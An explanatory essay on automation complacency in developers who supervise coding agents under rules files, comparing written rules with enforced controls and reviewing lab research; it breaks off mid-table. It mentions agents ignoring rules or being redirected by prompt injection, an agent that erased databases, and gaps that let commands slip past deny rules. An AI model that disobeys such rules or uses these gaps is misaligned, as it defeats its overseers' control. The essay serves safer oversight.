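# Automation complacency in people who supervise coding agents under written guardrails

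## Coding agents, written rules and the people who supervise them

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by itself, editing files and running commands. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent's supervisor, usually a software developer, sets its task, approves its actions and answers for its work. Supervisors often give an agent standing instructions in a rules file, a text file that the agent reads before it starts work on a project. The two common file names are AGENTS.md, an open format that agents from several companies read, and CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Claude Code.

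Rules files are now ordinary. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of them. Among the 89 most popular projects the share was 59.6%. The median project's instructions run to about 800 words, and much of the content is mundane: how to build the software, how to name things, how to word the description of a change. But 77.8% of projects with such instructions also prohibit something. (Zarzycki used language models to sort the statements into kinds, so that last figure is softer than the counts of files.)

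Many of these prohibitions are only requests, and nothing stops the agent from breaking them. Supervisors may come to assume that the agent can't break them, and so check it less closely than they should. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this automation complacency.

### One task, from instruction to review

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop, and one of the automated tests of its order system starts failing. The developer types "fix the failing order test". Two pieces of software handle the request. One is a language model, which takes in and produces text. The other is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes its actions to the computer and can block them. In Claude Code, the model is Claude and the harness is Claude Code itself.

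The harness first combines the vendor's instructions, the rules file and the developer's request into the model's input. The model then works in a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If the developer turns on plan mode, the model reads through the project and presents a plan for approval before it edits any source file.

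To act, the model proposes an action, such as running `npm test`, the command that starts the tests in many JavaScript projects. Before anything runs, the harness checks the proposal against its settings. It then runs the command, refuses it, or shows the developer an approval prompt. The prompt for `npm test` reproduced in Anthropic's permissions documentation shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and a question asking whether to proceed. The developer can answer yes, no, or yes with no further prompts for commands that begin with `npm test`. The last answer creates a lasting rule for the whole project, so one keystroke can approve hundreds of later commands.

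Many developers now see few such prompts. Claude Code has an auto mode in which a second model reviews most actions in the developer's place. According to Anthropic's glossary, recent versions start in that mode by default in the terminal. OpenAI's Codex similarly lets developers send approval requests to themselves or to an automatic reviewer.

The model uses the output of each action to pick the next step, and one request can set off dozens of actions. When the agent finishes, the developer normally sees the code change as a diff, a listing of the lines the agent added and removed. The developer reads or skims the diff, then accepts or rejects the work.

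### What there is to check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, stress that overseeing an agent involves checking what it did along the way, in addition to the familiar job of assessing its output. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers work, and found at least four forms of oversight. Developers configure the agent before they give it a task, plan the work with it, watch it while it runs, and review the result afterwards. Writing a rules file is part of configuring the agent, while reading a diff is part of the review and covers only the code.

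The difference matters because some actions leave no trace in the code. For example, the order test might fail because of stale records in a database table, and the agent might run a command that empties the table. This does no harm if the agent is connected to the test copy of the database, but in the live production database it deletes real customers' orders. The diff looks the same in both cases, with perhaps one corrected line or no change at all, so even a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code.

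Files can disappear in a similar way. The diff shows the deletion of a file that the project's version history covers, but not of a local data file or a file of passwords that developers deliberately keep out of that history. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them so that the developer can go back. But Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not track changes made by shell commands, and they cannot cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. The harness records every action and its result in the session log, so a supervisor who opens the log can find the deletion, but only after the data is gone. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention one real case of this type, in which an agent from the software company Replit erased databases.

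### One rule in four forms

A team can implement a rule such as "never touch the production database" in at least four ways, which differ in what happens when the model doesn't follow it.

The guardrail that takes the least effort is a line in the rules file, which the model treats as one more piece of text to take into account. Anthropic's documentation of CLAUDE.md describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. If the model ignores the line, the harness's permission rules treat the command like any other. A permission prompt may still appear, but it does not depend on the line. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation of that mode, the reviewing model also reads CLAUDE.md, so it may block the command because of the line. That is still a language model's judgement and not a fixed limit. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*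 (2026) says that for something that absolutely must not happen, "an instruction is the wrong tool". The model will follow the instruction most of the time, but it may fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, which is a hostile instruction hidden in a file that the agent reads.

The line can also fail because the model never received it. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. A developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md for personal preferences therefore switches off the team's AGENTS.md on that machine, including the production rule, even though anyone can still read the file in the project.

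A second way is an approval prompt. The team sets the harness to ask before running any command that begins with `psql`, the usual command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. If the model proposes such a command despite the rule, the harness pauses and shows it to the supervisor. The software enforces this pause even in auto mode, but the supervisor still has to read the command, recognise the address as the production server and answer no. A supervisor who has already approved forty commands that afternoon may approve this one too. The prompt also shows only the command itself. If the agent runs a script with a harmless name that connects to the production database, the `psql` rule does not apply, and any other prompt that appears will show the harmless name.

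The team can go further and have the harness block commands. A deny rule for `psql` blocks every matching command, and no narrower permission can make an exception. Anthropic says permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", so a matching command does not run even if the model ignores the written rule. OpenAI's Codex similarly lets a team use the opening words of a command to mark it as allowed, subject to a prompt, or forbidden, and the strictest matching rule applies.

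Deny rules have a limit, though, because they match the text of a command. A rule against `psql` catches it in the middle of a longer chain of commands, but misses it if the agent starts it by its full path or inside another shell. The rule also misses a Python script that opens its own connection. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. A hook can do better. It is a small program, written by the team, that the harness runs before each action, and it can inspect the whole command, for instance for the address of the production server. Most types of hook apply fixed logic, but two use a language model to decide, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the team wanted to remove.

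The last form sits outside the agent's software. An agent on a developer's machine can run any command the developer could, with any passwords and keys it can reach. If the only database password on that machine is for the test copy, the production server will reject the agent's login. This holds however the agent phrases the command, even if the supervisor isn't reading, the deny rule has a gap, or the model ignores the written rule. The protection fails if the agent can find a password with more access, such as one in a forgotten configuration file.

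Lecturers at UT Austin reduce the design of agent permissions to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? OpenAI divides Codex's controls the same way, into a sandbox, which limits where the agent's commands can write and whether they can reach the network, and an approval policy. A line in a rules file is a written rule, an instruction that holds only if the agent follows it, so it doesn't settle either question. The deny rule, the fixed hook, the sandbox and the restricted password are enforced controls, which software outside the model applies whatever the model decides, except for the gaps just described. The approval prompt is a mixture, because software enforces the stop and a person decides whether the agent may continue.

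A written rule against using the production database and a restricted password can look the same to a supervisor as long as the agent stays away from the database. The difference shows only when the agent tries to get in, because only the password can block it.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) note that researchers long studied the two separately, and try to bring them together. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and monitoring the machine competes with the others for their attention. A developer who answers messages while an agent runs in another window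 is in this situation.

Automation complacency is a failure to look at the available information, whereas automation bias is a failure to use it well. A supervisor who approves the command that empties the orders table without reading it is complacent. A supervisor who wonders whether the agent has touched production, reads in its closing summary that it used only the test database, and takes that as settled shows automation bias. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who use test results as guarantees that code is correct, which also appears to be automation bias. The same person can easily do both in one afternoon, but the two problems need different remedies because a reminder to look does little for a supervisor who is already looking at the screen.

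Neither term applies to every case of light checking. Each implies a standard, the checking that would have been warranted, and without that standard a quick approval is just a quick approval. A rough version of the standard is that a check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* the chance that the check would catch it, *L* the loss if it went through, and *c* the cost of the check. Take some invented figures. Reading a prompt properly costs ten seconds, or about 25 cents of a developer's time. It catches nine harmful commands in ten, and a harmful command costs $50,000. Checking then pays as long as more than about one command in 180,000 is harmful. Suppose a written rule cuts the rate of harmful commands from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The rule has worked very well, and the supervisor should still read every prompt. A restricted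 password that brings the rate for production commands to practically zero is another matter. Under that password, a supervisor who stops looking out for such commands is only being sensible.

Supervisors who check less when a safeguard is present may or may not be complacent, depending on what the safeguard actually does.

### The claim in four links

Critics argue that written rules give supervisors a false sense of protection, and that harm gets through as a result. This argument consists of four linked claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

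1. *Many written rules are unenforced.* Researchers can test this by comparing rules files with the settings, hooks and access rights around them, and by measuring how often agents break rules that nothing backs up.
2. *Supervisors believe that these rules protect them.* They may not. A developer can write "never touch the production database" in the spirit of a note on the fridge, with no illusions about its force. Surveys and interviews bear on this, as would a simple quiz on which of a project's rules the harness can block.
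3. *That belief reduces checking.* This one calls for an experiment in which chance decides who sees a rules file. Usage records alone could mislead in either direction, because the people who bother to write careful rules may also be the people who check carefully.
4. *Reduced checking lets harm through.* It would not if the supervisor could never have recognised the dangerous command anyway, or if a password or a backup caught the mistake later. Experiments can plant harmful actions and count how many supervisors miss, and investigations of real accidents can ask whether anyone had a chance to intervene.

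If any of the four links fails, so does the charge, at least in that form. Even if all four hold, the rule could still do more good than harm, because it also makes the agent less likely to propose the forbidden action. With the invented figures above, an attentive supervisor who catches 90% of harmful commands lets through 100 harmful commands in every million when there is no rule. With the rule, a supervisor who has grown careless and catches only 45% lets through 55. A supervisor who stopped checking altogether would let through 100, the same number as the attentive supervisor without the rule.

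## Why a safeguard might make people check less

If supervisors do check less once a project has a rules file, there are several possible reasons, and the remedy depends on which is right. Telling them which rules the harness enforces should help if they have a mistaken belief about the rule, but may do very little if their attention is elsewhere or they have become worse at spotting problems.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

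In Parasuraman and Manzey's model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. A busy supervisor gives the agent less attention because it mostly does fine without being watched.

A developer can start checking less without deciding to. They skip one prompt, nothing bad happens, and the next prompt is a little easier to skip. The harmless outcome is poor evidence that skipping is safe, because most prompts would have been harmless anyway, but it is often the only feedback the developer gets.

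Simple learning of this kind may be enough to produce complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation made of simple linked units. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect known from laboratory studies, as well as the influence of task complexity, variation in the machine's reliability, and periodically returning control to the operator. The network has nothing like a considered opinion about safety. People do have such opinions, so the simulation shows only that complacency could arise without them.

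On this account, a rules file reduces checking mainly by changing how the agent behaves. A good rule makes the agent more dependable, so the supervisor goes for long stretches without seeing a problem, and their attention drifts. The effect should be strong when the supervisor is busy and weak when watching the agent is their only job. It should build up over days of trouble-free use, and reading the file should make little immediate difference. Attention should drift even in supervisors who know that nothing enforces the rule.

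### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in chemical plants and other process industries. Designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that both tasks are harder than they look.

Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked well for a long time. A classic way to force them to look was to make them log the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they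 are. A developer can likewise press "yes" without noticing what they are approving.

Someone taking over from an automated system needs a sense of what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who returns from a meeting to an approval prompt for the agent's fortieth command has had no such preparation. Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run the process by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

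One of Bainbridge's design principles, that automatic systems should fail obviously, applies directly to written rules. When a deny rule blocks a command, the harness visibly refuses it, but nothing alerts the supervisor when a model doesn't follow a line in CLAUDE.md.

Bainbridge's argument is more about ability than willingness. If it is right, a supervisor may look at every prompt and still miss the harmful one, and this will get worse as agents improve, because failures will become rarer and supervisors will get less practice at handling them. The half-hour figure should not be applied to coding agents, however, because it describes people watching a source on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent produces a lot of text, nearly all of it unimportant. Finding one dangerous command in that text is a different task, though not obviously an easier one.

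Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent would then become harder to oversee without anyone intending it.

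Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. To support their claim of a decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on early evidence from people who wrote essays with AI help. Neither measures how well anyone supervises an agent over months.

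### Spending the extra safety

Economists have a different explanation, called risk compensation, in which people notice that they are safer and give up some of that safety to get something else they want. A driver with better brakes might drive faster, and a developer with a rules file might run three agents at once.

The best-known case is the seat belt. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that American safety regulation had made accidents less harmful to drivers, which encouraged them to take more risks. In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalled finding that the 1966 rules caused more accidents but made each one less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change.

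Other researchers doubted that the offset was so large, and the evidence fits a partial offset better than a complete one. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests have found some offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data, such as national totals. Totals cannot show whether the drivers who gained protection were the ones who became less careful. Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "primitive" and says that critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the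 effect.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people compensate completely for added safety, a theory known as risk homeostasis. His paper *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) proposed that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that people are willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this target level to the setting on a thermostat. If a new device makes driving safer than the target, drivers become less careful until the risk is back where it was. In one of the article's examples, German taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than other taxis, and their drivers drove more carelessly. Evidence from other settings is more mixed. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes compensation, which researchers can observe in behaviour, from homeostasis, a proposed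 mental mechanism behind it. It concludes that compensation is at best partial.

Under Wilde's theory, actual risk can stay away from the target only if people consistently misjudge it. Drivers get some correction because they hear about accidents. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to the right, serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend once road users found that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. A supervisor of a coding agent may get no such correction for months, because if an agent breaks a rule and does no visible damage, nobody updates their view of the rule. So even under Wilde's strict theory, misplaced confidence in a written rule could last a long time.

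A safeguard can make people less careful only if they know about it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage faster driving, but a shatterproof windscreen does not, because the driver never notices it. Similarly, a developer supervising a coding agent can see a prohibition in CLAUDE.md but may never learn that the database password on their machine opens only the test copy. The developer would then relax more because of the prohibition, even though it is the weaker protection.

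A safeguard may also make people bolder without any weighing of risks. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, mounted an eye tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and found that people wearing the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks. The tasks posed no danger that a helmet could reduce, and the researchers had presented it only as part of the eye tracker. They suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind and so made people bolder in general. If something similar happens with rules files, a page of stern warnings about databases could make a supervisor less careful about deleted files as well. One laboratory result is weak support for that conclusion, and studies of actual cyclists have had mixed results. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*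 includes one study that found no effect of helmets on speed and another that found an effect only in men.

### When each checker relies on the other

People also work less hard at a task when they think someone else is doing it too. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it can affect checking. The developer who wrote "never touch the production database" may expect whoever runs the agent to catch violations. The person running the agent may assume that the developer enforced that instruction with a deny rule. A colleague who reviews the diff may assume that someone watched the session. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they can leave nobody checking.

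Adding a second checker can make things worse, as these invented figures show. One careful checker catches 60% of harmful actions. Two such checkers who miss things independently catch 84%. But if each eases off and catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, slightly fewer than the one careful checker. The result is worse still if they tend to miss the same actions, for instance because both read the agent's closing summary and neither opens the log.

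In this explanation, the supervisor's workload matters less than the belief that another check exists. If it is right, supervisors would check less when told that a colleague, or the second model in auto mode, will also look at the work, even if the project has no written rules. They would check more carefully on learning that they are the only check. A newcomer who inherits a rules file would also check less than its author, who knows whether a deny rule enforces what the file says.

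### The human as the safeguard

A requirement that a person approve each action is itself a safeguard, and it can reassure the people who decide whether to use the machine. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms, such as the risk scores that judges consult before releasing a defendant. Existing research gave little reason to think people could oversee algorithms well. People often follow bad advice, and when they overrule the algorithm they often make the decision worse.

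Green argues that ineffective oversight requirements give policymakers and the public a false sense of security, so governments adopt algorithms they should have rejected. In his view, these requirements also shift the blame for failures from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who used it.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. The court was worried about errors, bias and due process, but Green objects that a judge's discretion fixes none of these, so the court should have examined the score itself more closely. In another case, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although the department's leaders had chosen the system and the chief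 had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green cites many studies to support the claim that people oversee algorithms badly, but the claim about false security rests on cases and reasoning. The Wisconsin court did use human discretion to justify allowing the score, but nobody can know whether it would have forbidden the score without that discretion.

Applied to coding agents, Green's argument predicts that managers will become less careful before a session even starts. A company that relies on approval prompts would be slower to add deny rules or restrict passwords, and after an accident it would blame the developer who approved the action. An experiment that observes only individual supervisors would miss this effect on managers.

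### When checking less is the right choice

These explanations all treat reduced checking as a fault, but it may not be one. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal, when the real fault may be poor system design. More fundamentally, they argued that anyone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere at the wrong moment, however well they divide their time. If a machine rarely fails, the best policy may be to check it rarely, and a person who follows that policy will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers must therefore work out how often an ideal monitor would check and show that people check less often.

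*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates a standard for how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. Applied to data from earlier experiments that had looked like evidence of complacency, the model gave mixed results. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable did divide their attention less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

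*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents an economic model of people who can process only limited information and must decide which contingencies to prepare for. They end up unprepared for an event if it is improbable and the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times. Approval prompts come close to this description, because the right answer is almost always yes and approving routine prompts doesn't prepare people for the rare one they should reject.

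The objection succeeds when the supervisor is right about the risk. When the supervisor is wrong, stopping checks can be a reasonable response to what they believe and still be a bad decision. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance describes, distinguishes people who fail to perceive a risk from people who perceive it and accept it. A developer who thinks the harness enforces a line in CLAUDE.md has failed to perceive the risk, while one who knows that it doesn't and skips the check to save time has accepted it. Better labels could help only the developer who is mistaken about what the harness enforces.

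### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows how much a wrong belief can cost. It adds one quantity to the earlier condition for a worthwhile check, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*: the chance *s* that a rule stops a harmful action. The supervisor can't observe *s* and has to act on a belief about it, so the supervisor inspects when

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one action in 500 is harmful (*p* = 0.002) and that a harmful action costs $50,000 (*L*). An inspection costs $5 (*c*), or a little over three minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, and catches 60% of harmful actions (*d* = 0.6). Inspection is slower and less reliable here than in the earlier example, where the developer read a prompt in ten seconds, because the harmful code is inside a script with a harmless name.

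With no rule, the expected loss from an uninspected action is $100. Inspecting the action costs $5 and cuts the expected loss by $60, leaving $40 because inspection misses some harmful actions. The total with inspection is $45, so inspecting is worthwhile.

Suppose the team adds a rule that the supervisor believes stops 95% of harmful actions. Inspection now seems to save only $3 per action, less than it costs, so the supervisor stops inspecting. That is the right decision if the belief is correct. But if the rule stops only 30%, the expected cost is $70 per action, which is worse than having no rule. With the same rule and continued inspection, it would have been $33.

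| Share of harmful actions the rule really stops | Cost per action if the supervisor inspects everything | Cost per action if the supervisor relies on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no rule) | $45 | $100 |
| 30% | $33 | $70 |
| 55% | $23 | $45 |
| 92% | $8 | $8 |
| 95% | $7 | $5 |

Relying on a rule alone is better than inspection alone only if the rule actually stops at least 55% of harmful actions. It must stop about 92% before the supervisor should stop inspecting. Between those figures, a project whose supervisor has stopped inspecting is better off than it was before the rule, but worse off than if the supervisor had kept inspecting.

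The model helps to tell some of the explanations apart. Suppose the supervisor knows that the rule has a 30% success rate. Someone who compares costs and benefits will still inspect every action. Someone who behaves like Wilde's thermostat, and keeps the expected loss at the old $40, will inspect only about 71% of them, and will stop inspecting once the success rate reaches 60%. An experiment could test this by telling people different success rates for a rule. Checking would decline gradually if they behave like the thermostat, but stop suddenly near the top of the scale if they compare costs and benefits.

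Bainbridge's worry corresponds to a fall in *d*. With the rule that stops 30%, a supervisor might inspect every action and still get worse at recognising harmful ones because they have become rarer. If inspection then catches fewer than about 43% of them, the total cost rises above $45 and the rule does net harm.

Incentives can produce the same neglect without any rule. If the supervisor bears only 5% of the loss, an inspection that saves the company and its customers $60 is worth $3 to the supervisor. That supervisor won't inspect at all, and a researcher who found a rules file in the project might wrongly blame the file.

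The model's biggest simplification is using a single value of *L* for all harmful actions. A rule might work in ordinary sessions and fail under a prompt injection, when the potential loss is largest. Suppose that out of every 20 harmful actions, 19 are ordinary mistakes that cost $10,000 each, and one is a planted attack that costs $810,000. The average loss is still $50,000. A rule that stops all the mistakes but never the attack stops 95% of harmful actions, as the supervisor believes, but prevents only 19% of the loss. Relying on the rule costs $81 per action, against about $37 with inspection.

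## Laboratory experiments on monitoring machines and shared checks

Psychologists have tested complacency in the laboratory since the early 1990s, at first with simulated aircraft. In later experiments they gave people a second checker, a warning label or a privacy setting, and tested whether the reassurance changed their behavior. None of this work involved a coding agent or a rules file. It is mainly relevant to two claims in the case against written rules: that people check less when they believe in a protection, and that checking less lets harm through.

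### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to notice the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant in one condition, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in the other.

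After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

This fits the idea that attention drifts towards whatever else needs doing. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that when a routine performs steadily, people can monitor it less closely and miss its failures. But they varied how the routine performed, not what people believed about it, so they did not test whether a belief about a rule has the same effect.

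Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked whether people can do worse with a computer's help than without it. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Those with it made errors of omission, overlooking problems because the aid hadn't flagged them, and errors of commission, following wrong recommendations even though other instruments contradicted them.

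Both mistakes could happen in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions. A supervisor might overlook a harmful command because the reviewer let it through, or accept the agent's statement that a deletion is safe when the session log shows otherwise.

A count of missed problems doesn't show why people missed them, however. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms may cause people to miss something that an alerting system failed to flag. The usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of these mechanisms.

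A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and how well people did. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (an average of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34 across nine). People with more automation also tended to understand the situation less well (−0.29 across 11).

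The trade-off looked steeper in six experiments where the more automated version helped to select an action as well as analyse information, with the first two averages at 0.68 and −0.90. A coding agent goes further, since it chooses its own actions and carries them out. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments. Participants also knew when the automation had broken down, because they had to take over the task, whereas a supervisor gets no such signal when an agent ignores a line in CLAUDE.md.

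Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people perform in complex workplaces. They accept the meta-analysis's selection criteria as reasonable, but argue that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so the behaviour of a complex system can't be deduced from experiments on simple tasks.

### Who follows bad advice

Researchers now broadly agree that automation bias exists but disagree about when it appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

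Multitasking mattered a great deal in the 1993 experiment, but automation bias doesn't seem to require it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that researchers have also observed the bias in people with a single task. It describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and says that the difficulty of verifying the machine's output may contribute. If it does, a supervisor with nothing else to do could still approve a long shell script without checking it.

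Some of the measured effects are large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

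Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions would have raised accuracy on the other images. It doesn't measure how the same people would have done without suggestions.

Evidence from other experts is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that didn't find the bias all gave domain experts tasks that fitted their work. Three other studies also gave experts such tasks and found the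 bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the machine's advice properly. Developers usually know their project and have to deal with its faults, so laboratory figures may overstate how careless they would be. The radiologists do not fit this explanation well, although they were in an experiment and not deciding anyone's treatment.

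### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a situation closer to that of a supervisor who thinks something else has already dealt with the danger. They asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received each board after an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected it and marked the defects in red. The researchers had actually supplied the marks.

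The marks were perfect for the first 240 images. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark. Among the 42 students in the final analysis, those working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, and those working after the robot found 3.30. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to be one-sided, and the two-sided value would be about 0.07. Cymek and colleagues had predicted the direction of the difference, but the evidence is still weaker than it first appears.

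The two groups appeared to work equally hard. Each image was blurred except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of a board people looked at and for how long. Both groups uncovered around nine-tenths of each image, with no significant difference in area or time. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. If supervisors do the same, a record of how long they keep an approval prompt open won't reveal the problem.

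Lack of practice could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate this from social loafing. By the time the unmarked defects appeared, students working alone had searched 240 images for defects themselves, while students working with the robot had seen every defect marked. The robot's partners may have been worse at searching because they had practised it less, which is closer to Bainbridge's worry about skills than to a belief that the robot would catch the defects.

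Related experiments have had mixed results. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone. In another experiment, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Performance did not differ, although people working with the robot tended to report the least effort.

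Even with the loafing, the robot's marks were well worth having. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects in the experiment. The robot marked 91 of the 96, and if its partners left those marks in place, the pair found about 98%. A weaker first checker would be another matter. On the five critical defects, people missed about 15% alone and 34% after the robot. If those rates held generally, and the first checker caught a share *s* of the defects, the pair would do better than one person alone only when

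(1 − *s*) × 34% < 15%

The first checker would therefore have to catch at least about 55% of the defects.

People do seem to adjust to a visibly poor partner, though. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found no social loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and that people sometimes work harder to make up for a bad one. The pair is most likely to do worse than a single inspector when the first checker seems better than it is. A written rule can seem more reliable than it is if the agent follows it in every ordinary session and breaks it only under a prompt injection.

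### Headlines without a warning

People can also infer protection that nobody promised them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a website puts warnings on only some false news stories. They suspected that readers would take the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

In the first study, 5,271 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines received an average rating of 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the other group, false headlines with a warning averaged 0.187 and those without one averaged 0.229. The increase for headlines without a warning was tiny, roughly a third the size of the decrease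 for those with one.

The effects were larger in the second study, which used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. It also included a group that saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | Would share, no stamps | Would share, only "FALSE" stamps | Would share, "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
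| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
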